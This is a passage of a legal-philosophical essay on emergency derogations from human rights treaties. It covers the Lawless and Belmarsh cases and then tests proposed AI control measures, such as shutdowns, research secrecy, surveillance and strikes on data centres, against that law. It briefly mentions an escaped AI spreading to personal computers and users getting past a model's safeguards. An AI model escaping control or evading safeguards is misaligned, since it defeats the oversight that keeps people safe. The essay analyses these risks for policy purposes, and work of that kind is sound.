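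Judges follow the same order when someone complains about an emergency measure. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), they first ask whether the measure is compatible with the right as it stands, and they consider the derogation only if it isn't. In 2021 they rejected a complaint that Romania's COVID-19 lockdown had breached the right to liberty, because they found that this right did not apply to the lockdown. They therefore did not need to consider Romania's derogation.

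### The conditions in Article 4

The drafters of the Covenant argued for years about whether to include a derogation clause. *The Administration of Justice During States of Emergency*, a chapter of a UN training manual for judges and lawyers, describes the debate. Britain proposed a clause in 1947 and warned that without one, a state at war might suspend the whole treaty. Lebanon found the term "public emergency" "very hazy", and Chile feared that the draft would permit every kind of abuse. France supported a clause only if it listed rights that no state could suspend. The final text has six conditions, most of which respond to these worries.

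The public emergency must threaten the life of the nation, which, as Chile pointed out during the drafting, does not mean the life of the government. Under the Siracusa Principles, the danger must be exceptional, actual or imminent, and must affect the whole population, though not necessarily the whole territory. It must also threaten people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone do not qualify.

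The government must officially proclaim the emergency, following its own constitution. This prevents it from claiming later, when sued, that an emergency had existed all along. The Siracusa Principles add that national law should set the procedure before any emergency begins.

Each measure must be strictly necessary, which limits how long it lasts, where it applies and what it covers. The UN Human Rights Committee requires one justification for declaring the emergency and another for each measure that follows. A government that can justify suspending the right to liberty in general still has to show why it needs to detain a particular group of people for a particular length of time. As a result, every right still applies to some extent, even after a valid derogation.

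The measures must also comply with the state's other obligations under international law, including the laws of war in an armed conflict. Almost every state has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which has no derogation clause, so a government cannot use an emergency under the Covenant to avoid its duties to children.

Emergency measures may not discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. The list omits nationality and political opinion, which looks like a serious gap, since frightened governments often turn on foreigners and opponents. The requirement of strict necessity partly fills that gap, because a measure that singles out one group without good reason is hard to defend as necessary.

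Finally, the state must immediately notify the other parties to the treaty, through the UN Secretary-General, which rights it has suspended and why. It must notify them again when it extends or ends the emergency. The Committee complains that many notices have been too brief and that some states have sent none. It examines emergencies whether or not it has received a notice. The Siracusa Principles add that a state that gives no notice may lose defences it could otherwise have used.

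### Which rights no state may suspend

The European Convention (1950) and the American Convention on Human Rights (1969) have clauses similar to the Covenant's. Article 15 of the European Convention also refers to war, and it lacks the Covenant's explicit requirements of proclamation and non-discrimination. Article 27 of the American Convention covers war, "public danger" or any other emergency that threatens a state's independence or security. El Salvador had asked for wording that would cover calamities that did not necessarily threaten security. Article 27 also limits derogation to the period that the situation strictly requires.

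The treaties differ most in their lists of non-derogable rights, which no state may suspend in any emergency.

| Right | Covenant, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 | American Convention, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Yes | Yes, except deaths from lawful acts of war | Yes |
| Freedom from torture and inhuman treatment | Yes, and from medical experiments without consent | Yes | Yes |
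| Freedom from slavery and servitude | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No punishment under retroactive criminal laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognition as a person before the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Freedom of conscience and religion | Yes, and of thought | No | Yes |
| No imprisonment for failing to fulfil a contract | Yes | No | No |
| Rights of the family and the child; rights to a name and a nationality | No | No | Yes |
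| Taking part in government | No | No | Yes |
| Court protections essential to the rights above | Not in the text | Not in the text | Yes |

Later protocols add a few more rights that states that accept them cannot suspend in an emergency. Several of these protocols concern abolishing the death penalty, and one European protocol forbids trying a person twice for the same offence.

All three lists protect the same four core rights: life, freedom from torture, freedom from slavery and freedom from retroactive punishment. The American list is much longer, perhaps because its drafters knew how often emergencies in the region had ended in military rule. It protects the right to take part in government, which would rule out much of what Mittiga thinks a climate emergency might justify. But the United States has never ratified the American Convention, so the Covenant is the only one of the three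 treaties that binds it. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. The Siracusa experts maintain that customary international law forbids even states that are not parties to the Covenant from suspending the four core rights.

None of the lists includes liberty or a fair trial as such, although both belong to the rights floor. Subsistence isn't listed either, because it falls under a separate UN covenant on economic and social rights, which allows limitations but has no derogation clause.

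The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has no derogation clause. The commission that monitors it concluded that states may not derogate even in a civil war. In a case against Chad, it found the government responsible for killings during such a war, even where nobody could prove that government agents had committed them, because the government had failed to protect people or investigate their deaths. This is the strictest approach on paper, but it carries the risk, which Britain mentioned in 1947, that a government that sees no lawful way to respond to a disaster may ignore the treaty.

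### Protections that are not on the list

The UN Human Rights Committee reads protections into the Covenant beyond those on its list, because a government could obey the list and still do terrible things. For instance, it could promise not to torture anyone and then hold prisoners in secret, where no one could check. The Committee says states must always treat prisoners humanely and may not take hostages, abduct people, hold them in unacknowledged detention, impose collective punishments or unlawfully expel populations from where they live.

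Courts must also keep working during an emergency. Only a court may convict someone of a crime, and it must presume the accused innocent. A detainee must always be able to ask a court to decide without delay whether the detention is lawful. The Committee reasons that non-derogable rights give little protection without a judge who can enforce them.

The Siracusa Principles set more detailed rules for detention. Officials must record every arrest and make the record public without delay. They may not hold anyone indefinitely, or keep a prisoner from contacting family, friends or a lawyer for more than a few days (three to seven, for example). If they hold people without charge, an independent tribunal must regularly review whether the detention is still necessary.

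These additions leave some room for emergency detention. A state that has validly derogated may hold someone without charge for a limited time if it records the arrest, lets her contact a lawyer and gives her access to a judge. It may not hold her secretly or indefinitely. A government could object that the experts have added to a list its drafters meant to be complete. But the Covenant already obliges states to provide an effective remedy when they violate a right, and it is hard to see how they could do so while denying prisoners access to the courts.

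### Two early tests of an emergency

In July 1957, Irish police arrested Gerard Lawless on suspicion of belonging to the Irish Republican Army (IRA) while he was travelling from Ireland to Great Britain. The IRA was then carrying out attacks along the border with Northern Ireland. According to the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts*, a 1940 law let a minister order the detention of anyone whose activities he considered a danger to public peace or state security. Ireland had brought this power into force three days before the arrest. It held Lawless in a military camp until December without charge or trial.

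The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Lawless in 1961. According to Law and Pluralism's summary of *Lawless v. Ireland (No. 3)*, the court found that his detention might have breached the right to liberty, but that the emergency was real and the measure strictly necessary. Lawless could have secured his release by promising to obey the law, and he could ask a special commission to examine the reasons for his detention. Judge Georges Maridakis cited the commission as a safeguard in a separate opinion, which Lexploria reproduces.

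The judges defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens "the organised life of the community". They applied this definition generously, though it sounds demanding. Lord Bingham, the senior judge in the House of Lords' *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), described the IRA activity behind the earlier case as "very low-level".

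The next important case went the other way. After a group of army colonels seized power in Greece in 1967, they suspended rights under the European Convention. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a complaint to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined cases before the Court did. In its report of 1969, the Commission set out four tests for an emergency:

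1. It must be actual or imminent.
2. Its effects must involve the whole nation.
3. It must threaten the continuance of the community's organised life.
4. It must be exceptional, in that ordinary limits on rights are plainly inadequate.

The Commission examined the evidence itself and found no emergency that justified the derogation. The fourth test includes in the definition of an emergency the rule that a state must consider ordinary limits on rights before derogating from them. A state that hasn't done so therefore cannot show that it has an emergency, however large the danger.

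The European Court of Human Rights has generally accepted governments' own assessments of whether an emergency exists, including those about Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey, though nobody in those cases disputed that there was one. In 2021, however, it rejected Armenia's claim that post-election demonstrations in Yerevan had threatened the life of the nation. The Court has also relaxed the second test by accepting that a crisis in one region can threaten the whole nation.

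### Belmarsh

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British government wanted to remove foreigners whom it suspected of terrorism but could not convict. It could not deport some of them because they would probably have faced torture in their own countries, and the ban on torture also forbids sending people to countries where they would face it. Nor could it keep them in detention, because the law allowed it to hold a foreigner for deportation only while deportation was under way.

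Parliament responded with Part 4 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. Officials could now detain a foreigner indefinitely without charge if the Home Secretary reasonably suspected him of being an international terrorist and believed he was a risk to national security. Britain derogated from the right to liberty to make this possible. No other member state of the Convention did so in response to the attacks. On 19 December 2001, officials detained eight of the men who later brought the case. They sent many of the detainees to Belmarsh, a high-security prison in London.

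The detainees could appeal to a special tribunal, which reviewed their cases regularly but could rely on evidence kept secret from them. They were also free to leave the country. One went to Morocco after three days, and another to France after nearly three months. Letting them leave makes the policy look strange, because a dangerous terrorist could presumably plan attacks on Britain from France.

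In December 2004 most of the judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency but found the detention scheme unlawful. The ruling could not free anyone, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. The men still in detention stayed there until March 2005, when Parliament replaced the scheme with restrictions called control orders, which could also apply to British citizens.

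The European Court of Human Rights reached the same two conclusions in 2009. It accepted that there was an emergency because national authorities are usually better placed to judge this, but it examined the measure more strictly because liberty is a fundamental right. British citizens also posed a terrorist threat, so detaining only foreigners failed to deal with the problem while placing the whole burden on one group. The government argued that foreigners were the more serious danger, but gave the Court no persuasive evidence, and British judges who had seen the secret material weren't convinced either.

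The judgment is a limited victory for liberty. In an extract quoted in ECHR Blog's *Two Grand Chamber Judgments Today* (2009), the Court described discrimination against foreigners as the core of its objection and accepted that the government had devised the scheme in good faith. It did not decide whether Britain could have detained suspects of every nationality. Even so, the case shows that a state can correctly identify an emergency and still take measures that the emergency does not permit. In the terms of the override argument, Britain had established a grave danger but not that the measure was necessary.

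### Dangers that have not yet struck

Al-Qaeda had not attacked Britain when the government derogated, and the detainees argued that the danger was neither actual nor imminent. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, holding that a state does not have to "wait for disaster to strike" before it acts, because derogation is meant to protect people from future risks. Judges should mainly consider what the government knew at the time, but they may take account of later events. Here they mentioned the London bombings of July 2005, which had shown that the threat was real.

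The detainees also relied on Lord Hoffmann, the one judge in the House of Lords who had denied that there was an emergency. In his view, terrorists could kill many people without threatening the nation's institutions or its existence as a civil community. The Strasbourg judges replied that they had never required such an extreme danger in earlier cases. A state can therefore derogate when the danger falls far short of Walzer's supreme emergency.

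Not every frightening possibility justifies emergency measures. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner had insisted on detailed information about a real and imminent danger, rather than general appeals to an increased risk of terrorism. The British government produced evidence of planned attacks, some of it in secret, and almost every national judge who considered it found the danger credible. The Siracusa Principles also forbid emergency measures based merely on "an apprehension of potential danger".

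The judgment also leaves one kind of imminence undecided. The Court called an attack imminent because terrorists might strike without warning at any time. Nobody asked it whether a disaster expected years from now is imminent when the last chance to prevent it is close. A government could argue that the purpose of protecting people from future risks covers both situations. But that would extend the ruling, and judges would probably want strong evidence that the chance was about to pass.

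The UN Human Rights Committee insists that derogations must be temporary, but the European Court of Human Rights does not require an emergency to be short. It accepted that the emergency in Northern Ireland had lasted for many years. The court considers duration when it decides whether emergency measures are necessary, and a state has to meet a stricter standard to keep them in place as the danger becomes less intense. This approach is more realistic than a fixed limit, but it depends on judges who are willing to tell a government that its emergency powers have lasted too long.

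### The pandemic

COVID-19 has been the largest test of these clauses so far. By 5 May 2020, states had notified international bodies of 36 derogations, according to the International Law Association's *Committee on Human Rights in Times of Emergency* (2020), which called the number unprecedented in times of peace or war. Many other governments imposed similar lockdowns without derogating, relying on their ordinary power to limit rights to protect public health.

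Lawyers disagreed about whether states should derogate. A poll in April 2020 by Strasbourg Observers, a blog about the European Court of Human Rights, had a close result. One argument against derogation was that most treaties already let states restrict movement and assembly to stop a disease, so suspending these rights was unnecessary. Another was that a derogation might encourage a government to go further than it needed to.

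Supporters of derogation answered that locking down a whole country was very different from an ordinary restriction. If judges approved it as one, they might later approve similar measures in calmer times. Derogating would keep emergency powers separate from ordinary ones, and it would oblige the government to announce them, explain them to other states and say when they had ended. Some lawyers think a state that suspends rights in practice has a duty to derogate openly. The International Law Association's committee left that question for a later report.

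The American legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Rethinking Derogations from Human Rights Treaties* (2021), noted that many more states had adopted emergency measures than had formally derogated. He treated this as a weakness in the system and proposed reforms, including better information from governments and more attention to the timing and scope of their measures. This seems more useful than choosing either limitation or derogation for every case. A short curfew needs only a limitation, and calling it a derogation would do little but cause alarm. But the worst arrangement is one in which a government takes emergency powers without admitting it, so if it wants to keep people at home for months, its critics need to know exactly which rights it claims to have suspended.

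### Rights without a price

The treaties combine two of the moral views distinguished in Janik's case. For most rights, they resemble threshold deontology with a sliding scale. A state may ban a march only for a pressing reason, and may hold people without charge only when the life of the nation is threatened. On torture and slavery, the treaties are absolutist. The Siracusa Principles allow no derogation from a list of rights that includes freedom from both, "even for the asserted purpose of preserving the life of the nation", and make no exception for a danger to all nations at once.

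The right to life is more complicated, because the treaties don't forbid every killing. Under the European Convention, police may use lethal force when it is absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence, and soldiers may kill in lawful acts of war. But declaring an emergency does not expand the circumstances in which a state may kill, so it may not murder an innocent person however many lives are at stake.

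Walzer's doctrine lets leaders deliberately kill innocent people, but only in an emergency that meets a very high bar. The treaties set a much lower bar, which a small campaign of IRA attacks was enough to meet, and they allow governments far less. Under the treaties, a larger emergency may justify longer curfews or more detentions, but never torture.

The UN Human Rights Committee gives two reasons for listing a right among those that states may never suspend. Some rights, such as the right to life and freedom from torture, are too fundamental to suspend. Others, such as freedom of religion and freedom from imprisonment for debt, are listed because suspending them could never help in an emergency. A threshold deontologist can easily accept the second reason but will doubt the first, because they think a large enough disaster could in principle justify overriding even a fundamental right.

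In *Human Rights, Emergencies, and the Rule of Law* (2012), the legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent offer a deeper explanation of why a state may suspend some rights in an emergency but not others. They compare a state to a fiduciary, such as a trustee or guardian, who has power over other people's interests and must use it on their behalf. On their view, a state's authority depends on its duty to secure the equal freedom of everyone under its power, including foreigners. In an emergency, it may have to suspend some rights temporarily to carry out that duty. But it has no authority to enslave or torture anyone, however many other people would benefit, because it cannot treat a person as a mere instrument and still be acting on her behalf.

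Their theory also explains the procedural conditions. A trustee has to account for how she uses other people's money, and a state accounts for how it uses power when it proclaims an emergency, notifies other states and submits to judges. The theory also fits Belmarsh, since the foreign detainees were under Britain's power as much as its citizens were.

A critic could reply that the state is also a trustee for the people who will die if it respects the rule. If torturing one person would certainly save everyone, a state that refuses seems to fail millions of people for the sake of one. But a guardian of two sick children may not kill one to provide organs for the other, even though she owes care to both. Her duty to the second child gives her no authority over the first child's body. The comparison is weaker if both children would otherwise die. If extinction were otherwise certain, even the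 victim might have agreed beforehand to a rule that gave everyone some chance of survival.

The theory is therefore better at explaining what powers a state can claim than what a person should do in the worst imaginable case. Even if Janik was right to kill the bystander, it wouldn't follow that a government could pass a law authorising its agents to do the same.

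## Testing AI control measures against human rights law

Human rights treaties allow a government to restrict a right in two ways, through ordinary limitation or through derogation. A lawyer can test any AI control measure by asking which right it affects, whether a limitation would be enough and, if not, whether the state could derogate. Some measures pass this test at the first step, while others cannot pass it.

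Legal scholars have written very little about derogation and AI. Recent work is mostly about whether governments have a duty to act. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people already have a right to government protection from catastrophic AI harm, and that a state may break international law if it fails to protect them from non-state killers, which would probably include AI systems. This duty is a good reason to act on AI, but it doesn't expand what a government is allowed to do, just as the police's duty to protect people from murderers doesn't allow them to torture a murderer's brother to find him.

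### Shutdown orders and compute caps

In June 2026 the United States government came close to ordering a shutdown. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, whose filters diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, and had given a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It had restored access by 1 July, after training a classifier to block a known way around the safeguards.

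The order did not require a state of emergency, because it affected no basic right. The Covenant doesn't protect property. A protocol to the European Convention does, and companies can rely on it, but it lets states control the use of property in the general interest. Legally, a cap on compute is much like a limit on how much explosive a factory may store.

The June order was still a poor example of a limitation on rights. The government did not publish it, explain its legal basis or disclose a specific national security finding. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Human rights law requires much the same when a state limits a right. Nationality was also an odd criterion, since a trick that got a foreigner past the safeguards would have worked as well for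 an American. The British government made a similar mistake at Belmarsh, with much worse consequences for the people involved.

Ordinary legislation could fix these faults. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again. He proposes a duty to keep dangerous systems stoppable and an emergency power to interrupt them at the infrastructure level. "Emergency" here means that officials must act fast. They can do so without suspending a right, just as a firefighter can break down a door without anyone suspending the right to a home.

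The hardest case is a system that has escaped. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats emergency shutdown separately from ordinary halts, because officials would first have to find the hardware running the rogue AI. Switching it off would be relatively simple if it had stayed in data centres, but much harder if it had spread to personal computers. Entering thousands of homes to do so would seriously interfere with privacy. A law could probably still allow such entry without derogation if it specified when officers may enter, confined them to the affected machines and gave owners a prompt hearing afterwards.

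A shutdown threatens a basic right mainly when people's lives depend on the system. Perez points out that even the stop button on an escalator can injure riders if someone presses it without cause. A regulator that may have to switch off a model used in hospitals should therefore make sure in advance that the wards can run without it.

### Secrecy of research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition of states restrict research that advances frontier AI or could undermine checks on compliance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on that proposal, distinguishes controlled research, which inspectors monitor, from banned research.

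Both kinds of restriction affect freedom of expression if they stop scientists from publishing. The Covenant lets a state limit expression to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. The Siracusa Principles tie national security to force or the threat of force, so this ground fits a stolen weapon design better than an accident. A government that feared an accidental loss of control would do better to cite other people's right to life.

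The law must also be clear. A ban on publishing a specified training method probably meets this standard. A ban on anything that "contributes to frontier AI" does not, because a statistician could not tell whether it covered her new sampling technique. The draft agreement is meant to be as narrow as possible and to leave safe, specialised AI alone, but it also allows the restrictions to expand to new approaches to AI. Each expansion would need its own justification and fair warning to the people affected.

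The UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights also recognises everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress, and obliges states to respect the freedom that research requires. States may limit these rights only by law, in ways compatible with the nature of the rights, and solely to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. Keeping the instructions for building a dangerous system secret could meet that test. Secrecy would be much harder to defend if it let a few favoured companies profit from a method while hospitals and universities went without it.

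A secrecy law would clearly go too far if it stopped researchers from revealing that a model was dangerous. The draft agreement relies partly on whistleblowers to detect violations, and voters cannot judge whether controls are necessary if the evidence is secret. Even if a state derogates in an emergency, it may not punish a scientist for a paper that was lawful when she published it, or for what she thinks. A narrow ban needs no derogation, and these punishments would be unlawful even with one, so declaring an emergency would achieve very little.

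### Mass monitoring

Privacy is not on any list of non-derogable rights, so a state may limit it in ordinary times and suspend it in a grave emergency. Monitoring everyone would probably still be unlawful, because there are less intrusive ways to find dangerous AI work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes intelligence gathering, whistleblower programmes and interviews with researchers, and aims to keep these checks non-invasive. Inspecting data centres and interviewing their staff would leave almost everybody else's privacy intact.

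In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights found that a Hungarian surveillance law breached the right to privacy, even though the government argued that it needed the law to fight terrorism. The law let officials monitor virtually anyone in the country without a judge's approval. Bostrom's surveillance tag would cover far more people and record much more about each of them.

A government might try to avoid that result by derogating. The International Law Association's final report on states of emergency (2025) cites El Salvador, whose legislature declared an emergency over criminal gangs in 2022 and allowed the authorities to intercept private communications without a court order. Derogation can temporarily relax the warrant requirement, but each measure must still be strictly necessary. Bostrom himself doubts that watching citizens would restrain the few states and companies racing to build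 superintelligence.

The case for monitoring would be stronger if AI let ordinary people design a deadly virus, but officials would still have to try checks on laboratories and suppliers of genetic material first. A week-long search of network traffic for copies of a stolen model, supervised by a judge, could well be lawful, but permanently recording everyone's life could not be, because it would be neither temporary nor strictly necessary.

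### Detention and exit bans

A state may arrest an engineer it reasonably suspects of stealing a model and bring her before a judge. It needs to derogate only if it wants to hold her without charge, and even then it may hold her only briefly and must give her access to a lawyer and a judge.

Most reasons for detaining AI researchers would not fit within those limits. If a government detained an engineer because she knew how to train a model, the detention would have no natural end, since she would not lose that knowledge. Detaining only foreign researchers would fail for the same reason as the Belmarsh scheme if citizens also had the knowledge.

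Exit bans are less severe. Everyone has a right to leave any country, including their own, but the Covenant lets states limit this right on grounds such as national security and the rights of others. A court could therefore stop an engineer from boarding a plane if there was good evidence that she was carrying stolen model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. But a general exit ban on AI researchers would keep them in the country merely because they hold state secrets, and the UN Human Rights Committee wrote in a 1999 comment on freedom of movement that a state may not do this.

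Turkey's response to the July 2016 coup attempt shows how easily governments combine these measures. According to the International Law Association, one emergency decree let the police hold suspects for up to 30 days without judicial review and cancelled the passports of people under investigation without a court order. A violent coup attempt is a much clearer emergency than a forecast about AI, but denying detainees a judge for 30 days still conflicted with the UN Human Rights Committee's requirements.

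### Denial of goods that people abroad depend on

The draft agreement on superintelligence would begin enforcement with diplomacy and economic sanctions. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Haiti and several other countries during the 1990s. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights monitors the covenant that protects food, health and other conditions of subsistence, and its *General Comment No. 8* (1997) covers the effects of such sanctions on ordinary people.

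It found that sanctions often disrupted supplies of food, medicine and clean water, and damaged basic health care and education. Sanctions could also strengthen the governments they were supposed to weaken, because elites profited from the black market and gained more control over the population. Exemptions for humanitarian goods did not solve these problems, because they were applied slowly and inconsistently and did not cover repairs to water infrastructure. A coalition that cut off electrical equipment to stop a data centre could therefore also stop the pumps at a waterworks.

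The committee accepts that sanctions are sometimes necessary. But whoever imposes them must consider people's rights when designing them, monitor their effects throughout and respond to any disproportionate suffering among vulnerable groups. The inhabitants of a country "do not forfeit" their basic rights because their leaders have broken international rules. The committee also rejects the argument that sanctions must cause grave suffering in order to work.

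On this view, a coalition may refuse to sell advanced chips to a country that rejects AI controls and may freeze its leaders' bank accounts, but it may not withhold insulin. The covenant on economic and social rights has no derogation clause, and its limitation clause is meant for restrictions that promote a society's general welfare. Depriving patients of medicine to put pressure on their government does not promote their society's welfare.

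The committee's position has legal weaknesses. Its comments do not bind states as the covenant does, and the United States has signed the covenant but never ratified it. The committee answers that the same principles protect vulnerable groups under general international law. That argument is easier to dispute than a claim under a treaty, but a coalition that relied on this gap would have to argue that it could starve people because it had never agreed not to.

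### Lethal force

Derogation does not widen a state's power to kill in peacetime, and a data centre guard is not attacking anybody, even if the model running there is dangerous.

A government that wants to bomb the building would therefore have to rely on the law of armed conflict. In an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) held that the Covenant still protects life during hostilities, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. Under that law, an army may never target civilians, but it may attack a military target even if some civilians nearby will probably die, provided the expected deaths are not excessive.

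The attack must also have a lawful basis. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force if the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Training a dangerous model is not an armed attack, but using one to destroy another country's power grid might be. The victim could then perhaps strike the data centre running the model.

The Court held that threatening to use force is illegal if the use itself would be, and gave the example of threatening a state to make it follow a particular political or economic path. A standing threat to bomb any data centre that trained a forbidden model would therefore usually be unlawful, even if it were never carried out. Walzer's reluctant defence of nuclear deterrence may make such a threat seem morally tolerable without changing its legal status.

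| Measure | Main rights | Is a limitation enough? | Could derogation cover it? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown orders and compute caps | Property | Almost always | Not needed | Unclear law; danger to people who rely on the system |
| Secrecy of research | Expression; sharing in science | Yes, if the ban is narrow | Adds little | Vague bans; hiding evidence of danger |
| Mass monitoring | Privacy | Only for targeted monitoring | Briefly, if at all | Strict necessity; permanence |
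| Exit bans | Freedom of movement | In individual cases | For a limited time | General bans; no access to a court |
| Detention without charge | Liberty; access to a court | No | Briefly, with a judge | Indefinite or secret detention |
| Denial of essential goods abroad | Subsistence, health and life | No | No | No clause allows it |
| Lethal force | Life | Only to stop unlawful violence | Only for lawful acts of war | The victims are not attacking anyone |

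### Where the derogation clauses fit extinction badly

The drafters of the derogation clauses had wars and uprisings in mind, so an advocate of emergency measures could object that failing a test designed for smaller dangers proves little. Extinction does differ from those dangers in scale, duration and the number of governments involved, but these differences mostly make derogation harder to justify.

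Extinction risk largely fits the reference to the life of "the nation" in the European Convention and the Covenant, because a danger to every nation is also a danger to, for example, Portugal. Portugal would find it harder to show that a measure is strictly necessary. If it detained its own AI researchers while American and Chinese laboratories carried on, the Portuguese might be no safer. Detention would be most effective in the countries with the largest developers, but those governments could order the developers to stop instead.

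Duration is a more serious problem. The draft agreement would remain in force until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Under a derogation, a state would have to keep showing throughout that time that each measure was still necessary. Ordinary limitations don't have this problem because they may be permanent. A government planning controls for the next 50 years should therefore choose ones it can justify as limitations, such as licences and compute caps, rather than ones it could justify only in an emergency, such as detention without charge.

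The clauses also let a state suspend only its own duties. *The Administration of Justice During States of Emergency* records that Uruguay supported a derogation clause during the drafting of the Covenant because it would make each state answerable to other nations for what it did in an emergency. If the United States derogates, it changes only what it owes to people under its power. India still owes the same duties to people in India, and American officials gain no authority over them.

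A coalition might reply that it needs no derogation to harm people abroad, because it owes them nothing under these treaties. The European Court of Human Rights gave this view some support in 2001, when it refused to hear a complaint about NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade, ruling that the victims were outside the jurisdiction of the states that bombed it. The UN Human Rights Committee takes a broader view of whom a state must protect. Even if the coalition is right, a gap in the treaties' coverage does not give it permission to harm people abroad. The law of war and the UN Charter still apply, and the rights floor protects people abroad as well as at home.

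### The defence of necessity

A state that cannot justify a measure under human rights treaties might turn to the general law on when states are responsible for breaking their obligations. Article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) recognises a defence of necessity. The act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community as a whole.

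The leading case on necessity concerns a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of locks and dams on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989, fearing damage to wildlife and to Budapest's drinking water. It argued that a state of ecological necessity excused it from the treaty. The International Court of Justice rejected this defence in 1997.

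The Court held that a peril may be imminent "however far off it might be", as long as it is already established that the peril will certainly and inevitably materialise. This is very helpful to people who worry about distant dangers, because it would cover the asteroid that will destroy the Earth in ten years. The holding also settles the question that the Belmarsh judges left open, at least for this defence.

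But AI does not yet meet the standard. The Court said that the "mere apprehension" of a possible peril is not enough, and that Hungary's uncertainties, however serious, could not establish a peril. Even on Hinton's estimate, humanity is much more likely to survive than not. A risk of that size is enough to justify regulation, but it does not make the outcome certain and inevitable.

Hungary also failed because it had alternatives. It could have protected the riverbed by discharging gravel into the Danube, and protected Budapest's water by treating it. The Court did not accept the higher cost of these methods as a reason to ignore them. Negotiations that might have changed the project were also under way. A government that bombed a data centre because inspections were expensive or talks were slow would face the same objection.

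The Court added that even if a state of necessity had existed, Hungary could not have relied on it, because Hungary had helped to cause it. This condition would make necessity harder to plead for the states most capable of drastic action against AI. The United States and China have the largest AI industries, and a government that has encouraged an AI race can hardly claim that it had no choice but to act because of that race. A country without an AI industry would have a better claim, but usually much less power to reduce the danger.

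*Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) describes the necessity defence as covering the breach of an obligation owed to "a less imperilled State". That description doesn't fit extinction, which puts every state in the same danger, but the wording of Article 25 may still allow the defence. An earlier draft required an essential interest "of the State", while the 2001 version refers to "an essential interest", so a state could argue that it was protecting humanity's survival as well as its own. The article's reference to the international community could support that argument, but it could also count against the state, because a measure that risked a world war would threaten the interests of every other state.

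Two further limits matter more for basic rights. A state cannot invoke necessity if the obligation itself excludes it, as treaties that list the rights a state may never suspend seem to do. Necessity also cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule of international law from which no state may depart, such as the bans on torture, slavery, genocide and aggression. The law of war is just as restrictive, because states wrote it for emergencies. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *necessity defence*, a state may invoke necessity only where the law of war expressly says so.

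Even when the necessity defence succeeds, it gives a state less than the override argument needs. The Court said that necessity would only have excused Hungary from responsibility for breaching the treaty. Its conduct would still have been a breach, and the treaty would still have bound it. Hungary accepted that it would still owe its partner compensation. A state is also not the sole judge of whether it faces a situation of necessity.

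### Precaution as a substitute for certainty

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle, which developed in environmental law, could require states to regulate AI even though scientists disagree about whether the existential threat is real. Under the best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The argument for extending the principle to AI is that it has already spread to public health and biotechnology, and that states that wait for proof may act too late to prevent an irreversible disaster.

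Nagy (2022) suggests that the Danube case could have ended differently if states had adopted this principle and the idea of fairness to future generations by 1997. An advocate of emergency measures might conclude that a modern court should accept a plea of necessity on weaker evidence about AI.

The precautionary principle is a persuasive reason to regulate early, but a weak reason to breach basic rights. The Rio Declaration refers to cost-effective measures to prevent environmental harm, and a fishing quota or a chemical ban differs greatly from imprisoning someone. The principle's legal status outside environmental law is also disputed. More importantly, a government can lift a compute cap if the fears behind it turn out to be wrong. Killing someone on the same evidence is hard to call cautious, because it can't be undone.

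### The question the Court would not answer

The nuclear weapons opinion contains the strongest legal support for treating survival as a special case. The UN General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court answered that their use would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but said it could not "conclude definitively" whether this was so in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the matter.

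The Court did not say that the law permits nuclear weapons when one state's survival is at stake, so one cannot simply infer from its opinion that the law permits lesser breaches when everybody's survival is at stake. Earlier in the opinion, the Court explained that any use of force in self-defence must also comply with the law of war, and none of the states that appeared before it claimed to be exempt from that law. Some argued that a small, "clean" nuclear strike could be lawful, but the Court replied that none of them had specified when, or shown that such a strike would not escalate. An advocate of bombing data centres also has to specify when a strike would be lawful and show that it would not escalate.

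The opinion also concerns a state defending itself against an enemy. It does not address detaining the state's own scientists or causing starvation in a country that has attacked nobody.

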